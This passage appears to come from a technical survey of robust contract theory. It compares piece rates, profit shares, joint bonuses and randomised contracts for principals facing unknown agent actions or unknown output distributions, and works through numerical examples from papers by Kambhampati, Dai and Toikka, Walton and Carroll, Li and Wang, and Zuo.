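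1. Whatever an agent expects, a success earns him at least 0.4. He therefore never accepts a chance of success below 1 − 0.25/0.4 = 0.375.
2. He knows that his colleague reasons in the same way, so he expects a success to earn at least 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.475. He therefore never accepts a chance below 0.474.
3. Repeating the argument raises this minimum towards 0.5.

When both agents succeed half the time, a success earns an agent 0.5 on average, the same as under the best piece rate. The principal therefore keeps at least 1/4 per agent however the agents coordinate, so the contract never does worse than the best piece rate. If they play her preferred equilibrium, her guarantee rises to 0.269, still well below the 1/3 from the bonus of 2/3.

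This contract matches the piece rate when the colleague shirks, whereas the earlier calibrated contracts match it when he works. The published paper shows that a principal who divides the weight between the worst and best equilibria still gains from such a contract. Its advantage over piece rates vanishes only if she puts all the weight on the worst.

### A principal who can assign probabilities

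A joint bonus can also save money when the principal maximises expected profit instead of worst-case profit. In Kambhampati's model of this case, the principal knows that the agents can work or do nothing, and that with some probability both also have a free action that succeeds less often than work.

Suppose work costs an agent 1/4 and always succeeds, while a free action succeeds half the time and is available to the agents with probability 0.2. The best piece rate is 1/4. When the free action is unavailable, the agents work and the principal keeps 0.75 per agent. When it is available, they use it and she keeps 0.375. Her expected profit is 0.675 per agent.

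If she pays 1/4 only for joint success, the agents make the same choices. When they work, both always succeed and she again keeps 0.75. When they use the free action, each earns 1/16 on average instead of 1/8, and she keeps 0.4375. Her expected profit rises to 0.6875.

This doesn't contradict the informativeness principle. The agents' results would be independent if the principal knew which actions they had, but she doesn't. A colleague's failure is a sign that the free action is available, and therefore that the agent has probably used it too.

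Joint pay is not always best for this principal. If the agents almost certainly have the free action and it succeeds nearly as often as work, she should pay them nothing and let them use it. For example, if they have it with probability 0.9 and it succeeds 90% of the time, she earns 0.81 per agent with no pay and 0.68 with a piece rate of 1/4. Kambhampati concludes that the Bayesian approach does not predict a single form of pay, whereas the worst-case model does.

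### Banks and telephone sales

Kambhampati suggests his argument may help explain why investors use banks. In a 1984 model, Douglas Diamond showed that one entrepreneur with two independent projects can raise more money than two entrepreneurs with one project each, because income from one project can cover losses on the other. Diamond's explanation is weaker for a large bank where different employees monitor different projects, since one employee's income does not cover another's losses. The bank can still tie part of each employee's pay to the other projects. Its wage bill then falls when employees manage their projects badly, which raises the worst-case return for investors.

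He gives more attention to the telephone salespeople described at the start, who made their calls alone but received pay for group sales. Their managers knew that a salesperson could always follow the company's script, but they could not list all the easier and possibly less effective ways to make a call. If salespeople tell one another about these shortcuts, managers have reason to fear that many will use them at once. Pay that depends partly on group sales would then fall, while the part based on individual sales would limit further shirking.

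Herries, Rees and Zax (2003), in *Interdependence in worker productivity*, found that the productivity of these co-workers was linked. They conclude that technology cannot explain the link, which fits Kambhampati's assumption that one agent's action does not affect another's output. The remaining possible causes are the group part of pay, peer pressure, shared supervisors and exchanges of information. The link seemed weakest among workers with the strongest individual incentives. It was important among workers with no individual incentives, and they conclude that peer pressure must be powerful for this group.

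These findings do not show that the company chose group pay for Kambhampati's reason. The study is about how co-workers affect one another, and it doesn't test whether a different contract would have earned the company more. Peer pressure would also be a reason to use group pay, and it would mean the agents were not fully independent. Kambhampati expects that adding peer pressure to the model would strengthen the case for joint pay.

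The company's pay formula also matches the model only under extra assumptions. With two agents who each succeed or fail, the individual target would have to be one success and the group target two, so that the group part paid out only when both succeeded. The data do not include the targets, and the company kept the details of its formula confidential. The individual part of pay was also nonlinear, which a model with only two possible results per agent cannot explain. Kambhampati leaves open whether the company's formula would be optimal with more output levels.

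*Workplace Knowledge Flows*, a later field experiment by Sandvik, Saouma and colleagues, tested joint pay and information exchange separately in a sales company. When the researchers rewarded pairs of workers for raising their joint output, sales rose during the experiment but not afterwards. When they encouraged workers to discuss sales techniques with a randomly chosen partner, average revenue rose substantially during the experiment and stayed higher after it ended. Techniques spread between colleagues, as in Kambhampati's story about the telephone company, but here they raised sales, whereas the worst-case principal fears techniques that save effort and lower sales.

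## Why the two worst-case models disagree

Dai and Toikka's best contract gives each agent a fixed share of the team's total, while Kambhampati's always rewards joint success and is never affine. The two models use the same criterion and the same assumptions about risk, limited liability and equilibrium. They disagree because the principal considers different unknown actions possible in each, and these actions can change a colleague's results only in Dai and Toikka's model.

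### Four contracts in both models

In the last section's example, each of two agents can work at a cost of 1/4 and succeed for certain. The team's total is 2 if both work. The table gives the principal's guarantee from both agents together.

| Contract | Agents may affect each other's results | Agents work independently |
|---|---|---|
| Piece rate of 1/2 | 0 | 0.500 |
| About 35% of the total to each agent | 0.172 | 0.172 |
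| Bonus of 2/3 each for joint success | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| Tournament, prize of 1 split on a tie | −1 | 0 |

Under the piece rate, agents who can interfere with each other may respond to cuts in output with further cuts, until they produce nothing. Independent agents produce a total of about 1 in the worst case, and the principal keeps half.

The equal share has the same guarantee in both models because its worst case is free riding, which is possible whether or not an agent's actions affect his colleague.

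The tournament wastes money even when the agents are independent. An agent's own success adds half the prize to his pay whatever his colleague does, so a prize of 1 creates the same incentive as a piece rate of 1/2. At worst the team again produces about 1, all of which goes to pay the prize. With a prize of b, the principal's guarantee is at most 2 − b − 1/b, which is never above zero. She could save money by paying only a sole winner, but by Kambhampati's result on relative pay, her guarantee would still be no higher than under the best piece rate.

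The joint bonus produces the largest difference between the columns. In both models, the agents have an equilibrium in which they succeed together at least a quarter of the time, by the potential argument from the last two sections. The principal therefore pays 4/3 a quarter of the time in both worst cases, or 1/3 on average. The models differ in what happens the rest of the time. Independent agents who each succeed half the time produce exactly one success half the time, and the principal pays nothing for it. Agents who can affect each other may instead fail together whenever they do not succeed together. The average total is therefore 1 with independent agents, which leaves the principal 2/3, and 1/2 with agents who can affect each other, which leaves her 1/6.

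If the agents may interfere, the principal can increase the joint bonus to about 0.71, which raises its guarantee to 0.172 and ties exactly with the best equal share. As with the two salespeople earlier, the tie occurs because work always succeeds, so the known technology lacks full support. If work succeeded 90% of the time, independently for each agent, the best equal share would guarantee 0.117 and the best joint bonus would guarantee 0.074.

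### Richness and Responsiveness

Walton and Carroll identify two conditions that a worst-case model needs for linear pay to be optimal. In their framework, a principal pays a counterparty, which may be one agent, a team or a firm, according to its output, a single number. For each contract, she has a set of possible responses, which are the probability distributions of output that she thinks might occur if she offered it. The set excludes distributions that the counterparty could produce but would never choose under that contract.

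- Richness: if a distribution is a possible response to a contract, so is every other distribution with the same average output and at least as high an average payment.
- Responsiveness: suppose a distribution is not a possible response to the old contract. Suppose also that a new contract pays no more for it on average, and pays at least as much on average for every possible response to the old contract. Then the distribution is not a possible response to the new contract either.

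Richness reflects the worry that the counterparty will find the most lucrative way to produce any given average. Responsiveness reflects the idea that the counterparty cares about average pay. A single agent who knows his options satisfies responsiveness, because he won't switch to an action he has already rejected when that action pays no more than before and his chosen action pays no less.

The joint bonus of 2/3 shows how the two conditions lead to linear pay. Suppose the agents can affect each other's results and we treat their combined pay as the contract. The team then receives 4/3 for an output of 2 and nothing for 0 or 1. In the worst case, it produces 2 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Average output is then 1/2 and average pay is 1/3, which is two thirds of average output.

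1. No possible response pays the team more than two thirds of average output. If one did, consider producing it only some of the time, and nothing otherwise, so that average output was again 1/2. This would pay more than 1/3, and Richness would make it possible. The principal would then earn less than in her worst case, which is a contradiction.
2. Replace the bonus with a linear contract that pays the team two thirds of output. Every response that was possible before now pays at least as much as it did.
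3. Take any average output below 1/2, such as 0.4. The team could reach it by producing 2 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise, which pays 0.27 under either contract. This was not a possible response to the bonus, since it would have left the principal only 0.13. By Responsiveness, it is not a possible response to the linear contract.
4. Under the linear contract, every distribution with an average of 0.4 pays the same. If any of them were possible, Richness would make the one in step 3 possible too, so none is.
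5. Average output therefore cannot fall below 1/2. The principal keeps a third of it, so she is sure of at least 1/6.

The same steps work for any contract with a positive guarantee. In general the linear contract does at least as well, and here the two tie. The principal can then look for the best rate, which here gives the team about 71% of output.

### Where independent agents break the argument

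Step 1 fails for independent agents. Under the same bonus, both agents might always succeed, which pays the team two thirds of output. Or each might succeed half the time, which yields an average output of 1 and pays the team 1/3 on average. Richness would also let the team produce 2 half the time and nothing otherwise, which has the same average output but pays 2/3 on average. That would require the agents' results to coincide perfectly, which independent agents cannot arrange.

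Independence therefore violates Richness. Responsiveness is not a problem in this example, because the agents' average pay has the same floor of 1/3 whether or not they can affect each other, and the floor depends on the contract in the same way. In *Supplement to "A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models"*, Walton and Carroll (2022) assume that the agents split the team's pay equally and play the equilibrium with the highest combined payoff. The floor then describes the team's possible responses almost completely, since a distribution is a possible response exactly when its average pay exceeds the floor. The floor is the highest value, over the known combinations of actions, of average pay minus the number of agents times their total cost. For the joint bonus this is 4/3 − 2 × 1/2 = 1/3. Independent agents face the same floor, but they cannot produce many of the distributions above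 it.

If the principal followed the steps above, she would replace the bonus with a third of the total for each agent. This would not lower her guarantee if the agents can interfere with each other, but it would lower it from 2/3 to 1/6 if they are independent.

Other restrictions on the responses favour other shapes of pay. Suppose the principal fears only that the counterparty will make a given distribution riskier without changing its average, not that it will switch to any distribution with that average. Walton and Carroll prove that if Responsiveness still holds, some concave contract, under which the pay for each extra unit never rises as output grows, does at least as well as any other. The joint bonus has the opposite shape, since it pays nothing for the first success and the whole bonus for the second.

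The supplement also covers a team in which one agent makes an intermediate good and the other turns it into final output. A supervisor who knows what both can do pays each based on the final output. Richness holds because the second agent might have a free action that produces any given distribution, whatever the first agent has made. Independence does not allow one agent's hidden action to override the other's work in this way.

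### Chains of command

Richness can also hold while Responsiveness fails. Walton and Carroll show this with a model in which a principal pays a supervisor according to output and the supervisor offers her own contract to the agent who does the work. The principal's best contract depends on what the supervisor knows.

If the supervisor knows everything the agent can do, both conditions hold and a linear contract is optimal. The same is true if she may know more than the principal but suspects that the agent has actions she doesn't know about, and so maximises her own guarantee.

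Linear pay still guarantees the principal less when she hires through a supervisor. In the earlier example, the agent can produce 1 at a cost of 1/4. A principal who hires him directly gives him half of output and guarantees herself 0.25. Walton and Carroll (2019), in *When are Robust Contracts Linear?*, derive the worst case when the supervisor is fully informed. The agent then has a continuous range of unknown actions, with costs that make the supervisor equally well off whichever she induces. She may induce the least productive one, which she can do without paying him. The principal's best contract gives the supervisor about 57% of output and guarantees 0.10. With a partly informed supervisor, the best share is 63% and the guarantee is 0.05. Walton and Carroll prove that direct contracting always guarantees at least as much as hiring through a fully informed supervisor, which in turn guarantees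 at least as much as hiring through a partly informed one.

Linear pay can fail if the supervisor knows exactly what the principal knows. Suppose they both know that the agent can produce 5 at a cost of 1, produce 15 at a cost of 6, or do nothing. The supervisor uses Carroll's one-agent formula to choose the agent's share of her own pay, so she aims for the action that maximizes the square root of her pay minus the square root of its cost.

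The principal would like the supervisor to aim for an output of 15. If the principal pays her 9.71 for 15 and nothing otherwise, the supervisor has no reason to aim for 5, and the principal's guarantee is 1.13. A linear contract that pays 9.71 for 15 must also pay 3.24 for 5. The supervisor then prefers to aim for 5, which gives her √3.24 − √1 = 0.80, compared with √9.71 − √6 = 0.67 for 15. The principal can make her aim for 15 with a linear contract only by giving her more than 78% of output, which keeps the guarantee below 0.93.

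Responsiveness fails between these two contracts. If the agent produces 15 with a probability of 15% and nothing otherwise, both contracts pay the supervisor 1.46 on average. For every response, the linear contract pays at least as much as the bonus. The bonus rules out the 15% response because the agent produces 15 at least 21% of the time under it. The response is possible under the linear contract because the supervisor aims for the smaller project and offers the agent weaker incentives.

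The nonlinear contract works by correcting the supervisor's choice of project, but it would not help if she might know of actions that the principal doesn't. In the worst case, she would then choose a new action that produces 15 some of the time and nothing otherwise, and paying nothing for an output of 5 would not discourage her.

Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse, which shows that Responsiveness is close to necessary. They let the counterparty produce different goods, such as a supplier's products, and let the principal's value for each good vary. They strengthen Richness and set aside some contracts that are never worth offering. If Responsiveness fails between two of the remaining contracts, some values of the goods make a nonlinear contract strictly better than every linear one. The result does not apply to independent agents, because they violate the stronger Richness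 condition.

### Which workplaces fit each assumption

Kambhampati uses the organisational psychologist Richard Hackman's distinction between real teams, whose members produce something together, and co-actors, who work side by side on separate tasks. Dai and Toikka's assumption suits real teams, such as a cabin crew, a research group or a partnership, where one member can make another's work easier or harder in ways the employer could not list in advance. The assumption also suits people with separate results who can take each other's customers or claim credit for each other's work.

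Kambhampati's assumption suits co-actors, such as the telephone salespeople who took their calls alone or bank employees who monitor separate projects. He points out that optimal pay rises with a colleague's success in both models, though it takes a different form in each.

Kambhampati's result justifies the joint bonus only when the agents' tasks are separate and their luck is unrelated. Salespeople in separate territories may be unable to affect each other, but a recession can hurt both. If the principal cannot rule out related luck, the guarantee of the joint bonus falls from 0.667 to 0.167, even though neither agent can affect the other's chances.

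Suppose each agent has two unknown free actions. Action A succeeds slightly more than 5/8 of the time, and action B slightly more than 1/4 of the time.

1. If his colleague works, an agent slightly prefers A to working. It lowers his average bonus by just under 1/4 and saves him a cost of 1/4.
2. If both use A, their luck may be so badly matched that they succeed together only a quarter of the time. By working, an agent could raise this to 5/8, but the extra bonus would not quite cover his cost.
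3. If an agent using B succeeds only when his colleague does too, his average bonus is as high with B as with A. A slight difference in the probabilities is enough to make him switch. The agents end up both using B, and they succeed or fail together.

Two successes then occur a quarter of the time and a single success never occurs, as in the worst case with interference. The piece rate still guarantees 0.50, because an agent's pay depends only on his own chance of success. Of the four contracts in the table, the piece rate is the best for agents who cannot affect each other but whose luck may be correlated.

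### A principal who is unsure

Suppose the principal does not know which model describes her workplace. Every case in Kambhampati's model is also a case in Dai and Toikka's, so if she ranks contracts by their worst case over both, she behaves as if her agents can interfere. In the example with certain success, she can guarantee herself at most 0.172, either with the 35% shares or with the joint bonus of 0.71.

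The two contracts tie under the worst-case criterion, but the principal has a reason to prefer the bonus. If the agents turn out to be independent, the bonus guarantees her 0.586, while the shares still guarantee only 0.172. The bonus of 2/3 would do slightly better with independent agents and slightly worse with interfering ones.

If work sometimes fails, she has to trade one guarantee against the other. With the 90% success rate, shares of 37% each guarantee 0.117 in either model. A joint bonus of about 0.79 guarantees 0.43 if the agents are independent, but only 0.074 if they can interfere. If she weights the two guarantees by how likely she thinks each case is, she should choose the bonus unless she is more than about 88% sure of interference.

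This comparison favours the bonus partly because it leaves out the bonus's second equilibrium, in which neither agent works. Fixed shares do not have this problem if the agents are independent.

The principal may also know that interference is possible but limited. Dai and Toikka's case against piece rates needs severe interference. In the poaching example, an agent who kept working while his colleague poached as aggressively as possible made a sale only 2% of the time. Suppose instead that nothing a colleague does can lower a working agent's chance of success by more than d. In any equilibrium, an agent with a piece rate of 1/2 must earn at least what he would get by working, which is (1 − d)/2 − 1/4. His chance of success is therefore at least 1/2 − d, and the principal's total guarantee is at least

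0.5 − d.

If interference can lower a working agent's chance of success by at most ten percentage points, the piece rate guarantees the principal at least 0.40. It beats the best fixed shares as long as d is below about a third. These results hold however the agents' luck is related and whichever equilibrium they play. A principal who can limit interference, for example by assigning separate customers, can therefore use a piece rate without ruling interference out.

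## When the principal knows average results but not their distribution

A sales manager may know that her staff sell ten units a month on average when they visit customers, but not how often a salesperson sells none or thirty. Li and Wang (2024) observe in *Robust Contracting under Distributional Uncertainty* that firms often have little data on the exact distribution of demand and rely on the average. In models of this situation, the principal knows all the agent's actions, what each costs and what it produces on average, but not how the results spread around that average. A contract's guarantee is now her lowest expected profit across all distributions with those averages. The agent knows the true distribution. As before, everyone is risk neutral and payments cannot be negative.

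Under affine pay, an agent's expected pay depends only on average output. If he receives 20% of output, an action that produces ten units on average gives him an expected payment worth two units, whatever the spread. His choice and the principal's expected profit are therefore the same under every distribution she considers possible. With a bonus for selling fifteen units, both could vary with the distribution, because the same action might earn the bonus often or never.

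### The lowest and highest results

In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues prove that some linear contract gives the principal the highest guaranteed expected payoff when output is a single number. Zuo gives a shorter proof.

1. Take any contract and draw a straight line from its pay for 0 to its pay for M. The line is an affine contract.
2. Suppose that every action can lead only to 0 or M, so an action with average R yields M with probability R/M. The two contracts then pay the same on average for every action. The agent makes the same choice under both, and the principal earns the same profit.
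3. The principal considers this case possible, so the original contract cannot guarantee her more than this profit.
4. The affine contract earns her this profit under every distribution, so its guarantee is at least as high.
5. Limited liability prevents the line from starting below zero. If it starts above zero, the principal can drop the constant, which saves money and leaves the agent's choice unchanged. If it slopes down, she does at least as well by paying nothing.

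An example from Li and Wang shows how poorly a bonus can perform. The result is 0, 1 or 2. The agent can produce 1/2 on average at no cost, or 1 on average at a cost of 0.1. The principal pays him 1 if the result is 2 and nothing otherwise.

| Possible spread of results | Chance of the bonus, free action | Chance of the bonus, costly action | Agent's choice | Principal's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
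| Both actions yield only 0 or 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | costly | 0.50 |
| The free action yields 0 or 2, the costly one always 1 | 1/4 | 0 | free | 0.25 |

The bonus guarantees the principal 0.25, the least she earns under any distribution. The linear contract from step 1 gives the agent half of output and earns her 0.50 whatever the distribution. Lowering his share to 20%, the smallest that makes him take the costly action, guarantees her 0.80. Changing the size of the bonus would not help, because the costly action might never produce a 2. Any bonus paid only for a 2 therefore guarantees her less than the 0.50 she would earn by paying nothing.

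In Peter Diamond's 1998 model, the agent himself chooses the spread of results. Li and Wang show that this harms the principal less than the worst-case spread does. In the worst case, the bonus fails to reward effort, and the agent would never choose such a spread. With the bonus of 1, he would take the costly action and spread its results between 0 and 2, which leaves the principal 0.50.

The linear contract protects the principal only if she has the averages right, including those of actions the agent does not take. Sales records show what the staff sell at their current effort, but not what they would sell if they worked less hard. The 20% share in the example depends on both averages. If the free action actually produces 0.6 on average, the agent prefers it under that share, and the principal earns 0.48 instead of 0.80.

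### One agent with several tasks

The argument with two extreme results does not work if the principal measures several things at once. Suppose an agent has two tasks, each of which succeeds or fails. Even if the principal knows how often each succeeds, she may not know how often both succeed.

Zuo proves that a linear contract still has the highest guarantee if the agent's cost rises at an increasing rate with effort and he can scale his effort down. The principal's benefit can be any function of his effort, so pay should be linear in what she measures even if her benefit is not.

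Suppose each success is worth 1 to the principal. The agent chooses the chances of success on two tasks, a1 and a2, at a cost of a1²/2 + a2²/2, and earns a bonus of 1 if both tasks succeed. Zuo's proof gives a linear contract that does at least as well as this bonus.

1. For each pair of chances, find the highest average pay that any distribution allows. Zuo calls this the concave envelope of the contract. On a graph, it is a lid that rests on the payments for the possible results. The bonus pays most when the two successes coincide as often as they can, so the envelope is the smaller of a1 and a2.
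2. Find the action that maximises the envelope minus the cost. Here both chances are 1/2, which gives an envelope of 1/2 and a cost of 1/4.
3. At this action, some flat plane touches the lid from above, and its slopes equal the agent's marginal costs. The plane is an affine contract, here a piece rate of 1/2 for each success. It never pays less than the bonus, and since the agent's rates equal his marginal costs, he chooses this action under it.
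4. Now suppose this action leads only to results for which the two contracts pay the same. In the example, both tasks succeed half the time and both fail otherwise. The agent then earns as much from the action under the bonus as under the piece rate. No other action can earn him more under the bonus than under the piece rate, so he chooses the same action under both.
5. The principal's profit is therefore the same in this case. Under the affine contract she earns it whatever the distribution, while under the original contract she may earn less.

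As in the case of a single output, the principal can drop any constant.

In the example, the piece rate guarantees the principal 0.50. The bonus guarantees nothing, because two successes might always coincide at one very low level of effort and coincide as rarely as possible at every other level. High effort would then never earn the agent more than it costs him, so he would choose the low level and produce almost nothing.

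*Linear Contracts in Multitasking* (Zuo, 2024) proved the same result earlier for tasks that either succeed or fail, but it used a fixed-point theorem to show that a suitable plane exists. The newer proof needs only the maximum in step 2.

### What the principal may also know

A principal might rule out the extreme two-result distribution in the simple argument. For example, she might know that every result is possible after every action. Li and Wang show that affine pay remains optimal in that case if cost rises with average output at an increasing rate.

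They look for a single possible distribution under which no contract beats the best affine one. One is enough because affine pay earns the principal the same under every possible distribution. Suppose more effort makes a sale more likely but has no effect on its size. A large sale is then no better evidence of effort than a small one, so the principal gains nothing by rewarding it out of proportion to its size. If a distribution of this kind fits what she knows, affine pay guarantees her the most. In one of Li and Wang's examples, such a distribution exists even though the principal knows an upper limit on the variance of each action's results.

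If the principal also knows the variance exactly, a nonlinear contract can guarantee more than any affine one. Li and Wang give an example with four possible results and two actions. One action produces 0.8 on average at a cost of 0.2, and the other produces 2.2 at a cost of 1.5. Both have a variance of 0.21. The best affine contract guarantees the principal 0.62, but a quadratic contract, which adds a term proportional to the square of the result, guarantees 0.70, almost the entire surplus.

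| Result | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best affine pay | 0 | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.86 |
| Quadratic pay | 0 | 0.27 | 1.20 | 1.86 |

A principal who knows the average and variance of the result also knows the average of its square. The average cost of a quadratic contract is therefore as certain as that of an affine one, and the quadratic contract gives her one more parameter to adjust.

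The principal's uncertainty can also be limited to luck. In Carroll and Meng (2016), *Robust Contracting with Additive Noise*, luck raises or lowers output by an amount that averages zero, and the agent sees his luck before he chooses his effort. A linear contract suits this setting because it rewards effort equally after good and bad luck. The model justifies linear pay only if the principal knows how bad the luck can get but not how good.

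Zhang's *Distributionally Robust Principal-Agent Problems and Optimality of Contracts* (2023) gives a more general condition that covers principals who can assign probabilities to the agent's possible technologies, principals who consider only the worst case, and those in between. Affine contracts are optimal if the surplus is convex under every technology and one technology is both the least productive and the least efficient. The condition fails if, for example, one technology is the least productive but a different one is the least efficient.

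### Several agents who know the distribution

The argument with two extreme results also covers a team that produces a single output, as long as the agents know the distribution. If only the lowest and highest results are possible, replacing each agent's contract with the straight line through its payments at those two results doesn't change anyone's average pay for any combination of efforts, so the agents play the same game and have the same equilibria. Affine pay therefore gives the highest guarantee to a principal who knows only the average output of each combination.

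A group bonus loses its advantage over profit shares when the principal knows only average output. In the earlier example, where average output was the sum of two efforts, a group bonus earned the principal 1 when she knew that output had no random part, while the best profit shares earned her 1/4. If she knows only the average, the most any contract can guarantee her is 1/4.

When the principal sees each agent's result separately, and each agent's average result depends only on his own work, a piece rate is optimal by a similar argument. The principal can't rule out that the agents' luck is unrelated and that each agent can get only his lowest or highest result. In that case, the informativeness principle implies that no scheme motivates risk-neutral agents more cheaply than a piece rate. A piece rate costs the same however the agents' luck is related, so no other scheme can guarantee the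 principal more.

The agents in the earlier example each succeed with probability 0.8 if they work, at a cost of 0.1, and 0.4 if they shirk. Each success is worth 1 to the principal. If the agents' outcomes are independent, a piece rate of 0.25 and a joint bonus of 0.3125 both earn her 1.2 in total. But she may not know how often the two agents succeed together.

- If both work, they might succeed together only 60% of the time, the lowest rate possible.
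- If one shirks, they might succeed together 40% of the time, the highest rate possible.

Working then raises an agent's average bonus by only 0.0625, which is less than his cost of effort. If two shirkers always succeed or fail together, both agents shirk in the only equilibrium, and the principal earns 0.55. She still earns 1.2 with the piece rate.

Joint pay did better in Kambhampati's model because his principal was sure that the agents' luck was unrelated.

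A principal with many separate agents must also decide whether to pay them all the same rate. Zuo's 2024 paper studies agents whose costs are homogeneous of degree k, meaning that doubling every effort multiplies the cost by 2^k. If a unit of effort on a task is worth θ to the principal, the best linear contract pays a rate of θ/k on that task's measured result.

The rate does not depend on the agent's productivity. Suppose θ is 1, one agent's cost is a²/2 and another's is 2a². Both should receive 1/2, although the first will choose an effort of 0.5 and the second only 0.125. If cost rises with the cube of effort, the rate is one third, as in Hurwicz and Shapiro's sharecropping model. Zuo suggests the rate's independence from productivity may help explain why franchises and online platforms offer everyone the same terms. YouTube, for instance, pays video makers 55% of advertising revenue.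 The result does not justify equal terms for agents whose costs rise with different powers of effort, such as one with k = 2 and another with k = 3.

Zuo's 2026 paper finds that when partners split a team's output, each partner's best share is proportional to the square root of the cost that partner bears, as in Dai and Toikka's model. This result assumes that increasing all efforts by the same factor raises average output by a smaller factor.

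### Agents who do not know the distribution

Zuo's 2026 paper also considers the case where the agents themselves know only the average output of each combination of efforts. The team produces one output, and the principal pays each agent according to it. Zuo looks for an ex-post robust equilibrium, a combination of efforts that is a Nash equilibrium under every output distribution with the known averages. The theorem needs two assumptions.

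- Every agent is essential, so average output is zero if any one of them makes no effort.
- Even if all agents work as hard as they can, average output is below the highest possible result. The distribution is therefore uncertain unless output is zero.

Under these assumptions, if any agent's contract is not affine, the only ex-post robust equilibrium is that nobody makes any effort.

The proof again uses the concave envelope, along with the convex envelope, which is the lowest average pay that any distribution allows for a given average result. If a contract is not affine, there is a gap between the two envelopes at every average between the lowest and highest results. Some distribution therefore gives the agent the same average pay for his intended effort and for slightly less effort. He then prefers the lower effort, so the intended efforts are not an equilibrium under that distribution.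 Zero effort by every agent is always an equilibrium, because an essential agent cannot produce anything alone.

Suppose output is 0, 1 or 2, and each of two agents is paid 1/2 if output is 2. Each chooses an effort e between 0 and 1 at a cost of e²/10, and average output is 1.8·√(e1·e2). If both choose e = 1, the team might produce 2 in 80% of cases and 1 in the rest. If one agent reduces his effort to 0.95, average output falls to about 1.75, but the team might still produce 2 in 80% of cases and only produce 0 instead of 1 in some of the others. The agent then loses no pay and saves about 0.01 in effort costs, so full effort is not an ex-post robust equilibrium.

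A combination of efforts qualifies only if it is an equilibrium under every conceivable distribution, so the theorem does not imply that these agents would stop working. If the only possible results were 0 and 2, and the agents knew it, full effort by both would be an equilibrium under the same bonus.

Uncertainty alone would not make cautious agents idle either. Zuo describes the agents as averse to ambiguity, and the usual model assumes that such an agent judges each effort level by the lowest average pay it could bring. In the example, when the other agent makes full effort, this lowest average is 0.40 for full effort and less for any lower effort. Full effort by both is therefore an equilibrium for such agents. The theorem excludes it because an ex-post robust equilibrium must hold under each possible distribution separately, not just when agents consider the worst case for each effort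 level.

The theorem shows that the principal needs affine pay if she wants work to be each agent's best response to the others' work whatever the distribution. It does not compare her profits under different contracts. Zero effort is still an equilibrium under affine pay, so she has to hope that the agents coordinate on working.

Dumav and Khan's *Moral Hazard, Uncertain Technologies, and Linear Contracts* studies which contracts are best for the principal when neither side knows the distribution, but with a single agent. Both sides judge a contract by their own worst case, and the agent knows at least as much as the principal. The optimal contracts are linear and align the two sides' pessimistic expectations, even if the principal does not know exactly how much their information differs.

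## Randomising, asking the agents and learning over time

In the worst-case models so far, the principal chooses one contract, offers it once and asks the agents nothing. She could instead draw her contract at random, ask the agents what they can do, or hire agents in turn and learn from each one.

### Why a lottery helps

The worst unknown action depends on the contract, so no single technology is worst for every contract the principal might draw at random.

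In the earlier example, one agent can produce 1 on average at a cost of 1/4. The best single share is 1/2, which guarantees the principal 0.25. She could instead offer a share of 1/4 with probability 0.4 and 1/2 with probability 0.6, with the agent seeing his share before he acts. The table gives her profit from this random offer if he also has a free action.

| Average output of the free action | Profit if she draws 1/4 | Profit if she draws 1/2 | Average profit |
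|---|---|---|---|
| almost nothing | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| slightly more than 1/2 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

If the free action produces almost nothing, the agent takes it only when his share is 1/4. If it produces slightly more than 1/2, he takes it at either share, but the principal keeps more of the output at 1/4. No other technology leaves her with less than 0.30. To see this, let e1 and e2 be his average output at the low and the high share.

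1. At the high share he can earn 1/4 by working, so whatever he does there costs him at most e2/2 − 1/4.
2. At the low share he could take that same action and earn at least e2/4 − (e2/2 − 1/4), which is 1/4 − e2/4. His actual choice earns him at most e1/4, so e1 + e2 is at least 1.
3. The principal's average profit is 0.4 × 0.75 × e1 + 0.6 × 0.5 × e2, which equals 0.3 × (e1 + e2). It is therefore at least 0.30.

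The lottery helps only if the agent's technology does not depend on the draw. If the worst case could differ for each share, the principal would be guaranteed an average of only 0.15. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that the technology should usually not depend on the draw. The principal may be unsure which agent she will meet or which production methods exist, but a draw made just before the offer cannot change either. A lottery held after the agent has acted would not help, because a risk-neutral agent responds only to his average pay.

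### The best lottery

Kambhampati proved in 2023 that some lottery over two linear contracts beats the best single contract whenever that contract pays the agent anything. His proof left open whether lotteries that include nonlinear contracts could do better. Kambhampati and colleagues show that for any lottery over finitely many contracts, the principal can replace each contract with a linear one, keep the probabilities the same, and guarantee herself at least as much.

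The proof extends the duality argument for a single contract. This is difficult because an action that is worst under one contract remains available under all the others, so changing one contract can affect what the agent does under another. The paper shows that the principal can always replace the contracts one at a time, in some order, without lowering her guarantee.

The best lottery draws a share between 0 and a top share α\*, and the probability that the share is at most α is

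ln(1 − α)/ln(1 − α\*).

The probability of drawing a share close to α is therefore proportional to 1/(1 − α). Since the principal keeps 1 − α of each unit, an extra unit of output is worth the same to her at every share, once weighted by how often she draws it. The probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 had the same effect in the simpler lottery. Her average profit then depends only on the agent's total output across all the shares. That total is the amount by which his payoff rises as his share goes from 0 to α\*, because each small increase in the share raises his payoff in proportion to his output. He earns nothing at a share of 0, so the total must be at least what the known actions would earn him at α\*. If the best known action at that share produces E at a cost of c, the guarantee is

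(α\*E − c)/(−ln(1 − α\*)),

and the principal chooses α\* to make this as large as possible.

In the paper's example, the agent can produce 4 on average at a cost of 1, or 5/4 for free. If the principal uses a single contract, her best choice is to pay almost nothing and rely on the free action, which guarantees her 1.25. In the best lottery, the top share is about 0.618, and the guarantee is (4 × 0.618 − 1)/0.962 = 1.53. The agent also gains, since his share now averages 36% instead of almost nothing. Removing the free action and dividing the other numbers by four gives the example of an agent who produces 1 at a cost of 1/4. The top share is again 0.618, and the lottery raises the guarantee from 0.25 to 0.38.

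The ratio of the best lottery's guarantee to the best single share's guarantee has no upper limit. If producing 1 costs the agent 0.81, the best single share guarantees 0.01 and the best lottery guarantees 0.047. If it costs 0.98, the best lottery guarantees about 29 times as much as the best single share, though both amounts are tiny.

The principal does not have to commit to the result of the draw. In the example with the guarantee of 0.38, the worst technology is a range of actions that leads the agent to produce 0.38/(1 − α) when his share is α. The principal then earns 0.38 from every share she might draw, and no other contract earns her more against this technology, so she has no reason to draw again. A menu of contracts would not help either, because she would still earn at most 0.38 from whichever contract the agent chose.

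### Lotteries for several agents

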